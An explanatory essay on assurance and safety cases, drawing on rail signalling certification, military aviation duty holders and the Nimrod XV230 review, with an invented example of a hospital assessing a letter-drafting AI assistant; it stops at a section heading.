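# Assurance cases for AI systems used inside institutions

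## What is an assurance case, and what must it show?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use and setting. The property can be security, fairness, reliability or anything else people need to depend on. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call the argument a safety case, and most of the practice developed around safety. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines assurance cases for services and organisations too.

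Organisations usually write a case before a decision, such as whether to build, buy or license a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker. The burden of proof lies with the writer, since the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Validity is a separate requirement because an argument can convince its readers and still be wrong.

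### Safe for what, and where

A system can be called safe only for a particular use and by a particular standard. Hawkins (2025), a safety researcher at the University of York, illustrates this in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* with a pump that delivers insulin. His top claim is that the pump "is adequately safe for routine use", and he defines each term before arguing for the claim. The pump is the device described in a particular design document. Routine use means use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard to the level that the relevant guidance demands. The case would not cover a nurse's use of the same pump for some other treatment.

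Engineers of automated vehicles specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and call them its operational design domain, or ODD. For a driverless car, these might be dry motorways in daylight. Buhl and colleagues use the term "operational context", which may be very wide for a publicly available AI model because many people use it in open-ended ways. An institution can narrow the domain by deciding which staff use a model and for which task. A narrower domain leaves less to prove, provided that somebody keeps the use within it.

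### Why the reasoning has to be written down

The three basic parts of an assurance case are claims, arguments and evidence. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from Adelard, the consultancy that devised the CAE notation, defines a claim as a statement that readers can judge true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as a reliability report. The argument is a description of how the evidence supports the claim.

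Good evidence still needs an argument, which newcomers tend to skip because the evidence seems sufficient. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin explained this need in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on his model, present it as an exchange with a challenger. When somebody makes a claim, the challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?", and the answer is the data. The challenger may accept all the data and still ask, "How do you get there?" Answering that takes a general rule, not more facts. The rule, which Toulmin called a warrant, is that data of this sort entitle people to draw conclusions of this sort.

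The scheme has three further parts. Backing is the reason for trusting the warrant, and it varies by field. A lawyer may cite a statute, and a demographer may cite a census. A qualifier, such as "probably", marks how strongly the warrant supports the claim. A rebuttal names the circumstances in which the warrant should be set aside. In safety decisions, people often disagree about the warrant. Two engineers can accept the same test results but disagree about whether those results apply to next winter's service. Writing the warrant down gives them a definite statement to dispute.

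### An invented example: the clinic letters

The following case is invented. A hospital buys an assistant, built on a language model, that drafts the letters which its clinics send to a patient's family doctor after an appointment. The hospital doctor who saw the patient must read and approve each draft before it goes out. A "serious error" is one that could change the patient's treatment. The top of the hospital's case might look like this:

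- Top claim: the assistant is acceptably safe for drafting letters after routine adult outpatient appointments at this hospital, where a doctor approves every letter.
  - Model: fewer than 1 in 100 drafts contain a serious error.
    - Evidence: two clinicians compared 1,000 drafts with the records of the appointments and found 3 with serious errors.
    - Defeater: all 1,000 drafts came from four clinics that keep full, typed notes, and the assistant will also serve clinics that do not.
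  - Doctors: the doctors who approve the drafts correct at least nine in ten of the serious errors.
  - Hospital policy: the rules confine the assistant to routine adult letters, and no letter leaves without a doctor's approval.
  - Monitoring: the hospital finds out about serious errors in letters already sent, and withdraws the assistant if they become too frequent.

If the first two supporting claims hold, fewer than 1 letter in 1,000 goes out with a serious error. The policy claim is needed to show that the assistant stays within the conditions where the figures in those two claims apply, and the monitoring claim is needed because either figure could be wrong or become wrong later.

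Toulmin's questions fit the step from the evidence to the claim about the model. The data are the 3 faulty drafts in 1,000. The warrant is that the error rate in a fair sample is a good guide to the rate among all drafts of the same kind. The backing is statistical. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a random sample of 1,000 would contain three or fewer faulty drafts only about one time in a hundred. So the claim is very probably true, unless the sample was unfair.

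That "unless" introduces a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Hawkins would call this one undercutting, because it casts doubt on the warrant but not on the count of three. A rebutting challenge disputes the conclusion itself, as a later audit would if it found 20 serious errors in 1,000 new drafts. The hospital could answer the first defeater by testing drafts from the other clinics, or it could limit the top claim to the four clinics it has tested. Hawkins wants the writers to look for such challenges at each level of the tree as they build it. If only a later reviewer looks for them, the writers spend months collecting support for a conclusion they have already reached.

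### Two ways to draw it

The outline above would be enough for a small case. Real cases contain many more claims, so engineers draw them as diagrams. The two common notations are CAE and the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows a case as a tree of goals, strategies, context and supporting evidence. Their symbols differ, but their parts correspond closely to each other and to those of Toulmin's scheme.

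| Part of the reasoning | Toulmin | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement to be shown | claim | claim | goal (rectangle) |
| The facts it rests on | data | evidence | solution (circle) |
| Why the facts support it | warrant | argument | strategy (parallelogram) |
| Why that reasoning is sound | backing | no separate element | justification (oval marked J) |
| The setting in which it holds | no separate element | text within the claim | context |

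In GSN, an arrow with a solid head joins a goal to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head joins it to its context. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. The 2021 version of the standard also has symbols for challenges, so the defeater about the four clinics could appear in the hospital's diagram beside the evidence it challenges.

Neither notation requires a writer to state the warrant. GSN allows goals to be connected directly, with no strategy between them, and Adelard treats the argument box as optional where the approach is simple or the audience knows it well, which is rarely true for AI. Feakins and colleagues object to one published safety argument for an AI model, in which test evidence is linked directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A reader cannot tell from the diagram why those tests should be enough to establish such a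 broad claim.

A correct diagram can therefore contain a poor argument. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO's *Systems and software engineering*, sets requirements for their structure and contents, but not for the quality of those contents. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, warns of "a false comfort in complexity" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* and recalls GSN drawings that were yards long.

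### Hazards and acceptable risk

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In the hospital, one hazard is an approved letter that gives the wrong dose of a drug. Nobody has been harmed at that point, but the family doctor may act on the letter. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard. For example, the hospital might copy doses straight from its prescribing record so that the model never writes them. If engineers can't remove a hazard, they make the harm less likely or less severe. Some risk nearly always remains, and the duty holder (the named person or body answerable for it) must accept it or pay for further controls. Haddon-Cave therefore endorses the advice of two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe".

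British safety law requires remaining risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson 2002), by an official in Australia's offshore safety section, explains that controls should be in proportion to the risk and that cost counts, so the greater the risk, the more an employer must spend. A duty holder may stop reducing risk only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. A program that compares each dose in a draft letter with the prescribing record would cost the hospital little, so leaving it out would be hard to justify under ALARP. The cost of having a second doctor read every letter might be grossly disproportionate, but the hospital would have to show the comparison of cost and gain.

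Other cases use a fixed limit. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a large AI model in which risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million. Such a limit gives a reviewer something definite to check, provided someone can measure the probability. Under ALARP, a system that meets the limit still needs a further control if a cheap one is available.

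### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

The count of errors in 1,000 drafts is evidence about a product. The training records of the two clinicians who counted them, or proof that the supplier followed a recognised development standard, are evidence about a process. Buhl and colleagues hold that the top claim must concern outcomes, so a claim that the developer used the best available tests cannot replace the claim that the system is safe enough. Hawkins separates the two kinds of evidence within the tree. Everything in the main argument must play a direct part in the causal chain leading to a hazard, and process evidence goes into a separate argument about confidence, attached to the item it supports. The clinicians' training belongs in that second argument because it makes the count of three errors more believable without making any letter safer.

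Feakins and colleagues argue for evidence about how a system was developed. They say an aircraft engine is fit for service because its makers made sound decisions throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They think that safety cases for AI rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. Tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to try, and a careful process gives some reason to expect good behaviour beyond them. But a careful process can still produce an unsafe product, so process evidence alone cannot support the top claim.

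### Checklists, test reports and system cards

A hospital that buys software will already hold documents about its safety, such as a completed checklist, but none of them is an assurance case. The person who writes a checklist decides which steps are enough for a whole class of systems, and the user confirms having taken them. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) that is now under review, criticises this approach for applying one standard to everything and for turning governance into box-ticking after the event. Detailed rules can work when the hazards are well understood, as they were for power presses. Wilkinson notes that Britain's 1965 power press regulations, enforced by inspectors, were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents. But for a new kind of system, nobody yet knows which steps a checklist should include.

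A test report gives results under the conditions of the test. The report on the 1,000 drafts would be the same whether the hospital planned to have doctors check the letters or to send them unread, but the danger would be quite different.

In a system card, an AI developer describes a model's capabilities, the tests it has run and the safeguards it has added. According to Feakins and colleagues, these cards contain an implicit argument about risk that readers have to reconstruct. The developer also writes one card for all customers, without knowing this hospital's clinics, notes or doctors. The hospital can use all of these documents as evidence, but it has to supply the claim, the setting and the reasoning itself.

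### From nuclear licensing to AI

Safety cases entered British law through nuclear licensing. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, as Wilkinson recounts, a nuclear plant needs a licence before it can operate, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case. ONR, the present nuclear regulator, still uses such conditions. In 1972 an inquiry under Lord Robens set out the general principles that those who create a risk must control it, and that regulations should set goals without prescribing how to meet them. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and after the Seveso disaster in Italy two years later, a European directive led to rules that made manufacturers assess their own major hazards in a written report. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The railways adopted them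 too, with their own rules about who must argue for what. Researchers at York devised GSN in the early 1990s, and by 2014, according to figures that Feakins and colleagues cite, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in that notation. AI developers took up the idea around 2024, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks and the UK's AI Security Institute made them the subject of a research programme. Feakins and colleagues complain that most of this work justifies a finished model at release, whereas in the older industries the case begins with the design and lasts until the system goes out of service.

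## How does rail certification build a case from component to operator?

European railways accept signalling equipment on the basis of a safety case, which suppliers write to shared standards. EN 50126 covers managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over a system's whole life. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and prescribes the contents of the safety case. BSI published the British version of the newest edition, *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), in May 2026 and will withdraw the 2018 edition in May 2029.

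A safety case under EN 50129 has six parts:

- Definition of the system: the exact equipment and version that the case covers.
- Quality management report: how the supplier kept mistakes out of design and manufacture.
- Safety management report: how the supplier found the hazards, set safety requirements and checked the design against them.
- Technical safety report: why the design is safe, what happens when a component fails, and which conditions the users must observe.
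- Related safety cases: the other cases on which this one depends.
- Conclusion: the claim that the system is adequately safe, provided that its users observe the conditions.

The two management reports supply the process evidence, and the technical safety report supplies the product evidence. The part on related safety cases links one company's argument to another's. Its writer must either show that the new system meets each condition attached to those cases or pass that condition on to the next user.

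### Product, application and installation

A signalling system combines many products, and many railways use the same products, so EN 50129 provides for safety cases at three levels. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), shows how the three levels fit together on one group of lines in Wales.

A generic product safety case covers an item, such as the terminal on which signallers enter temporary speed limits, wherever a railway might install it. A generic application safety case covers products that work together for one type of use, such as that terminal, the computer that gives trains permission to proceed, and the interlocking, which prevents conflicting routes. A specific application safety case covers a single installation, such as the one on the Cambrian lines, and has separate parts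 for the design and the physical equipment.

Generic cases save work because once one country's authority has accepted a generic product or application, authorities elsewhere can accept it without a further assessment. In BSI's text, this "cross-acceptance" does not extend to specific applications, because no two lines are quite alike.

O'Sullivan's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* lists what Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, expects from applicants. Only an application-specific case can support authorisation, so a generic case is not enough to open a line. Applicants must identify the equipment precisely, including version numbers, modification status and position on the network. If a section of the checklist does not apply, they must keep the heading and explain why, so that readers can see the topic was not forgotten.

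### Conditions that pass from supplier to railway

A supplier cannot control how a railway uses its product, so its case holds only under stated application conditions, which may concern installation, maintenance or staff behaviour. The railway's own case must show that it meets these conditions.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows how much can depend on such conditions. It displays the permitted speed to the driver and brakes the train if it goes too fast. *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), by the rail industry group UNISIG, requires that the equipment on a train let the train exceed a safe speed or distance at most once in a billion hours. The trackside equipment has the same limit. To divide these limits among the components, UNISIG had to make assumptions about the railway, including how often drivers make mistakes. It assumes that a driver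 fails one time in a thousand at a simple task covered by training, and one time in ten when ETCS misbehaves in a way that is clear to an attentive driver but not obvious.

These assumptions strongly affect the calculated risk. If a display fault arises once in a million hours and drivers miss one such fault in a thousand, a train is in danger once in a billion hours. If they miss one in ten, trains are in danger a hundred times as often with the same equipment. UNISIG describes its figures as a compromise between national views and between high-speed and conventional lines, so a railway has reason to check them against its own drivers. A railway that differs significantly from the assumptions may miss the safety targets even though its equipment meets every requirement. It must analyse the difference and may have to add protection of its own.

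Some conditions lead directly to rules for staff. On lines without lineside signals, UNISIG assumes that a fixed marker shows drivers where to stop. The marker cannot show whether the way ahead is clear, so the railway needs a procedure for authorising drivers to go on. *Degraded situations (DEG)*, from the EU rail agency (ERA), has such a rule for trains stopped by a fault in reading a track beacon. If no new permission to proceed arrives, the driver cannot pass the end of the existing permission until the signaller authorises it.

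The right rule can also depend on which product the railway has installed. SUST, the Swiss accident investigation body, describes the rules that apply when detection equipment shows a section of track as occupied. If the equipment uses track circuits, which sense trains through the rails, the first train must run slowly enough to stop for anything the driver sees. If it uses axle counters that staff can reset, the first train may run at full speed. SUST wanted the Swiss transport office to examine whether the cautious rule should apply in every case.

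Railways also discover hazards that suppliers did not foresee. UNISIG's *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022) collects serious, easily overlooked ones, mainly from reports by earlier projects. In one entry, a train reverses during shunting and moves to a neighbouring track without passing a new beacon. It then reports its position relative to the last beacon it passed, and the control computer may send it a permission meant for the other track. UNISIG classes this as a hazard that railways can control with engineering or operating rules. The log includes suggested controls, but each project is still responsible for its own complete risk assessment.

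### From a signalling product to a signaller's check

The path from a product to a worker's rule is well documented for the Cambrian lines because RAIB reconstructed it after the arrangement failed there in October 2017. A control computer, rather than lineside signals, gives each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. European requirements call for that computer to meet safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4), the highest of four grades, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

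The computer held temporary speed limits in memory that a restart erased, and it restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year. After a restart, the server behind the signallers' terminal sent the limits back. But the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed the terminal and server only to SIL 2, and compensated for this with a human check. The user manual told signallers to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list before clicking the icon that let trains run again.

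This check could work only if the screen received its information by a different path from the one that sent the limits to the control computer, but nobody wrote that condition down. Engineers in France drafted the software requirements and a team in Spain wrote the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that the two paths had to be separate, and the team used one piece of software for both paths.

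On the evening of 19 October 2017 the control computer restarted and that software failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The software sent no speed limits to the control computer and left the old display on the signallers' screen, with green flags at every limit. A signaller who followed the manual exactly would have found nothing wrong. The next morning four trains ran without the limits. One went through a stretch at 80 km/h that was limited to 30 km/h so that people at a level crossing had time to see trains coming. No accident resulted.

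The control centre then changed the rule. At first, staff had to re-enter the limits by hand and run a test train after every restart. Later they had to restart the computer a second time and verify the limits with a separate data logger, which gave the check its own source of information for the first time. RAIB also recommended a technical solution that would make the signallers' check unnecessary. The rail regulator, ORR, closed that recommendation in March 2024, as Stewart told the investigators in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2024).

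Years earlier, Ansaldo STS had solved this problem on a French high-speed line with a version of the same system by moving the limits to memory that survives a restart. It could have done the same in Wales, but thought the signallers' check made this unnecessary.

### The independent assessor

In rail, an independent assessor joins the supplier and its customer in judging a case. The draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) defines independent safety assessment as a judgement on whether a product meets its safety requirements and is fit for its intended purpose in relation to safety. Independence means having no part in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity. On the Cambrian project, Lloyd's Register Rail was the assessor, and a panel at Network Rail, which owns the track, was responsible for the decision.

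Lloyd's Register Rail, the assessor, came close to identifying the weak point. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, based its argument for the terminal on the version for the French line. The assessor objected, in its most serious category of comment, that it had seen no full independent assessment of that version. Ansaldo STS replied that no product safety case existed because the French customer had not required one, and sent the customer's own review instead. The assessor accepted this and closed the comment, and the panel lost a chance to see how far the project had departed from the normal process. The review also described a version of the French design that the supplier later changed.

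RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the fault. It also found that neither the assessor nor Network Rail's review groups had instructions to examine the terminal's detailed requirements, where the missing condition belonged. Independence does little to help an assessor find faults in documents outside its remit. RAIB recommended that Network Rail define both the assessors' role and its own role as client when it buys such systems. Network Rail has since reported its actions complete, according to RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* (2023).

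### Three ways to accept a risk

EU Regulation 402/2013 sets out how a railway must judge the risk of a significant technical, operational or organisational change. The foreword to ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2019), the Slovak edition of the 2018 EN 50129, cites the regulation as part of the standard's mandate. For each hazard, the company that proposes the change can justify accepting the risk in one of three ways.

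A company can address a hazard by following an accepted code of practice. The code must be widely recognised in the railway industry and relevant to the hazard. For example, a coach builder that follows the recognised standard for body strength does not have to calculate the risk that the body will collapse.

It can compare the new system with an existing one that has similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings. The existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. The argument for the Cambrian terminal was much like this, but the French system had no safety record because it had not yet entered service when the assessor closed its comment.

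Or the company can estimate the risk explicitly and compare it with a criterion. For a technical failure that could directly cause a catastrophic accident with many deaths, a 2015 amendment to the regulation sets the limit at one failure per billion operating hours. If the failure would endanger only a very small number of people, the limit is one per ten million hours.

An independent assessment body checks that the company has applied the method correctly, but the company remains responsible for safety.

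Most of this help is unavailable for components learned from data. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) found no generally accepted code of practice for using such components in safety-critical systems, on railways or in other industries. Driverless metros are a poor comparison for a main-line train because they run in a protected environment. The remaining option is explicit risk estimation, which the safe.trAIn research project has attempted for trains that must detect obstacles.

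### When whole companies needed a safety case

The cases described so far cover equipment and changes to it. From 1994 to 2006, Britain also required a safety case from each railway company. Under the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994, which accompanied privatisation, a company could not run trains, operate stations or manage track without an accepted safety case describing its risks and how it controlled them. Train operators submitted their cases to Railtrack, which then owned the track. Railtrack submitted its own to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator.

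On 5 October 1999 a train leaving London passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with an express, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years, while the companies held accepted safety cases. Critics also objected that Railtrack was judging the safety of its own paying customers. New regulations in 2000 moved that task from Railtrack to HSE but kept the requirement for company safety cases.

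The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 ended the company safety case. Since then, train operators have needed a safety certificate, and companies that manage track have needed a safety authorisation. To get either, a company must show ORR that it has an adequate safety management system, meaning standing arrangements for finding, controlling and reviewing risk.

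The explanatory note to the 2006 regulations, which made this change, presents them as the British implementation of EU Directive 2004/49/EC. Article 1 of the directive gives its purpose as safer railways and better access to the market for rail services, partly through a common regulatory structure. Certificates of the same type in every country suited that purpose. Although the change came after the Ladbroke Grove crash, neither text justifies it by a finding that company safety cases had failed.

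The change also left safety cases for equipment in place. Ireland still accepts either form of assurance about the company, since O'Sullivan's checklist allows a railway to prepare a project's safety case under a certified safety management system or a regulator-approved company safety case. Under CRR guidance, once new equipment is in service, the railway can use its safety management system to manage open hazards and the supplier's application conditions for them.

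### What carries over to a buyer of AI

The three levels would suit the invented hospital whose assistant drafts clinic letters. The supplier could write a generic product case for the model and a generic application case for drafting letters, and the hospital would write the specific case for its own clinics. The supplier might require that clinics keep full, typed notes and that a doctor compare every draft with the original record. The hospital would then need evidence that it meets both conditions, such as an audit of the notes and proof that doctors have time for the comparison. England's health service already divides the work between supplier and hospital in its rules for clinical software.

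The failure in Wales also suggests how to word a condition. "A doctor checks each letter" is too loose, because the doctor could compare the draft with a summary written by the same model, and a mistake that appears in both can go unnoticed. The condition should name the record that the doctor must use and explain why, so that nobody later substitutes the summary to save time.

A signalling case applies to a fixed configuration, and EN 50129 has requirements for later modifications. But a hospital that accesses its model over the internet may not control when the supplier changes it, or even find out. The hospital therefore needs to impose its own condition on the supplier, through a contract requiring the supplier to keep the version fixed or give notice before changing it.

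Rail can also rely on a shared rulebook. Drivers on Britain's main lines follow one national Rule Book, so a condition such as "the driver obtains the signaller's authority" describes an action that trained people already know. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight current and former railway staff recruited through the drivers' union. Two interviewees said that learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. The route designers in the group believed that "Safety is when all of the rules are followed", and expected small changes to the rules after each incident.

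The account comes from only eight people, but it fits the way UNISIG's hazard log grows from the experience of earlier projects. It also shows a limit of the method, because rules that improve after incidents need a history of incidents. Hunter and colleagues point out that nobody can declare even a new line safe on that basis. A hospital that starts to use a language model has less experience to draw on. It has to write its own rules for checking drafts, train its doctors in them and show that the doctors follow them. A shared log of faulty letters would at least let hospitals learn from one another's mistakes.

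The rail standard EN 50126-2 assumes that railways and their suppliers already have company policies on quality, performance and safety, according to a summary by the Estonian standards body EVS (2017). Britain could drop the company safety case in 2006 because the certificates that replaced it still required companies to show how they managed risk. An institution with no such certificate for its use of AI must include the argument about its own management in the case for the model.

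## How does defence certification tie a case to the people who carry the risk?

British defence, like rail, builds safety cases in layers, but in military aviation a named officer owns the top layer. The company that supplies an aircraft makes the safety case for the aircraft itself. The officer responsible for its operation then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and is personally accountable for that decision.

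The company's duties come from Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). The standard covers anything that could put life at risk, from a pump to an air traffic control service, and it binds a company through its contract. Ready-made products are not exempt. A supplier that has followed a civilian standard must show that its work meets equivalent requirements, or do the extra work needed to meet them.

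### From hazard log to safety case report

The contractor and the ministry first agree what the contractor will supply and how much of the surrounding system it will analyse. A firm that makes radios may not know how a squadron will use them, so it cannot estimate how often a failed radio would lead to a death. It must still record how the radio can fail, how likely each failure is and what it has assumed. Someone who knows the operation can then finish the analysis.

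The contractor keeps a hazard log of every accident sequence it has identified, with the hazards and their causes. The log normally also gives a target probability for each hazard and lists outstanding corrective actions. The contractor must keep the log current so that the ministry can see throughout the contract which hazards are under control.

For each hazard, the contractor estimates the severity and likelihood of harm and then chooses controls in a fixed order of preference: removing the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, adding an engineering control, relying on procedures and people, and finally using protective clothing and monitoring. Each control becomes a safety requirement, which engineers must be able to trace back to its hazard and forward to the evidence that the design meets it. They must also do work that could reveal that the system does not meet its requirements,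 so a contractor that runs only the tests it expects to pass has not complied.

The safety case draws its evidence from this material. The full case may stay with the contractor, which instead delivers up to three shorter documents, each for a different reader:

- Safety case report: gives the official accountable for the purchase the main argument and evidence. Where evidence is missing, it must explain why the ministry could operate the system anyway.
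- Information set safety summary: gives system integrators and operators the known failure modes, assumptions and limits.
- Command summary: gives those accountable for the system in service the assumptions and limits on which its safe use depends.

Under the standard, only an "accountable person" can judge that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The contractor cannot accept the risk on the ministry's behalf.

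### The officer who accepts the risk

In British military flying, the accountable people are called duty holders. *Aviation Duty Holder*, a regulation from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which oversees this flying, sets out three levels. The head of each armed service is automatically a senior duty holder and appoints the other two levels by name. Operating duty holders are two-star officers, such as air vice-marshals, and own the safety case for each type of aircraft in their charge. Delivery duty holders usually command air stations. The MAA must endorse both kinds of appointment, on evidence that includes experience of supervising flying.

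A companion regulation, the Military Aviation Authority's *Air System Safety Cases*, allows each case only one owner at a time. While the ministry is buying a new aircraft, the official in charge of the programme owns the case and gathers the evidence, including the contractor's. The operating duty holder must review the case and take ownership of it before service flying puts anyone's life at risk.

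The duty holder then signs a Safety Statement, personally declaring that every risk to life from the aircraft is ALARP and tolerable within a defined context, and listing any concerns about the case. The duty holder must review the case at least once a year, and should also review it when there is an accident, a design change or a new use for the aircraft, or when the rest of aviation has adopted a safety device as good practice. A duty holder who finds a risk that is not demonstrably ALARP and tolerable should stop routine flying.

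The signature is meaningful because the person signing has that power to stop. In the invented hospital whose assistant drafts clinic letters, the equivalent person would be a senior doctor who can switch the assistant off, not a purchasing manager who can only complain to the supplier.

The checks on the duty holder become weaker over time. The MAA requires independent assurance of the case before the aircraft enters service. After that, the duty holder carries out the yearly assurance, mainly through a working group they chair. An officer who has signed a Safety Statement therefore leads the review of whether it still holds. If the context changes, the duty holder must "strongly consider" another independent review, but need not commission one.

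### Training, maintenance and operating limits

The MAA requires the case to cover eight "lines of development", which include training, personnel, infrastructure and logistics as well as equipment. An invented example shows how these enter the argument. A transport aircraft can spill fuel through a vent if its tanks are nearly full during refuelling in the air. The contractor cannot redesign the vent for two years, so the case relies on other controls:

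- Claim: the risk of fire from spilled fuel is tolerable and ALARP until the contractor replaces the vent.
  - Operating limit: crews stop refuelling when the tanks are 90 per cent full.
  - Training: every crew has practised stopping at that level in a simulator within the past six months.
  - Maintenance: mechanics inspect the seals around the vent every 200 flying hours.
  - Equipment: the fuel gauges are accurate enough for crews to observe the limit.

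A different organisation may supply the evidence for each of these claims. If a squadron short of mechanics starts inspecting the seals every 400 hours instead of every 200, the argument for flying the aircraft no longer holds, even though its design hasn't changed. The mechanics' manager therefore needs to know that the safety case depends on the 200-hour interval. The regulation makes the case's owner responsible for explaining such dependencies to the head of each supporting organisation.

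The Ministry of Defence's procedure *In-Service Safety Management System* applies the same principle to equipment of all kinds, not only aircraft. The controls that engineers choose during development determine what the armed service must later provide, such as enough staff or suitable training facilities.

Together, such limits form an operating envelope, which resembles the operational design domain of an automated vehicle. In war, a commander may need to go outside the envelope. The commander then accepts the additional risk in place of the duty holder, and must be ready to justify the decision afterwards. Within 72 hours, in all but the most exceptional circumstances, either the duty holder should extend the envelope or the activity should end. People will sometimes break the conditions of a safety case, and this rule establishes in advance who is responsible for the risk.

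In civil aviation, the aircraft's manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue that their own part is safe. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains that this works because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood context. Military uses vary so much that somebody has to argue that the whole system is safe.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

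Much of this system dates from after the loss of Nimrod XV230, an RAF patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a hot-air duct in a bay beside one of the fuel tanks ignited the fire. The fuel most probably came from an overflow during refuelling, or less probably from a leaking coupling. The danger had built up over two decades. The original manufacturer fitted a duct to carry hot air between the engines in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

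A safety case should catch this kind of interaction between old and new equipment. Regulations made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In November 2004, during that work, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

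### How the fire hazard stayed open

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems identified the danger from the hot-air duct and entered it as hazard H73. But *The Nimrod Review* records that the company left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. H73 was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

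The project team could have found this out by reading the reports carefully, but it signed them off without doing so. It had let a relatively junior person manage the work without adequate supervision, and had not involved enough of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The team then classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not.

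QinetiQ's job was to catch such mistakes, but it never clarified its role. It did not check whether BAE Systems had classified the risks properly or included evidence that the controls worked. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, who asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The assessor on the Cambrian railway lines had at least raised the right objection before accepting a weak answer. The ministry had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

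Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to follow up an open hazard, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

A long record is evidence, but it supports less than people tend to assume. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fatal fire. If conditions stayed the same throughout, that record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that such fires happen less than once in 100,000 hours. The Nimrod's conditions had changed, because its permanent refuelling equipment was only about half as old as the aircraft.

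Cost cuts and reorganisation also contributed. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation that supported the RAF's aircraft had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. A report on the Nimrod in the same year had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Haddon-Cave singled out ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior figures who had overseen the cuts.

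Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. No one can test that conclusion, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports BAE Systems' response that "The cause of the accident will never finally be determined". The criticism of the safety case does not depend on the exact source of the fuel, because BAE Systems had left a potentially catastrophic fire hazard unassessed, and the customer and its adviser had approved the work.

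### What the ministry adopted

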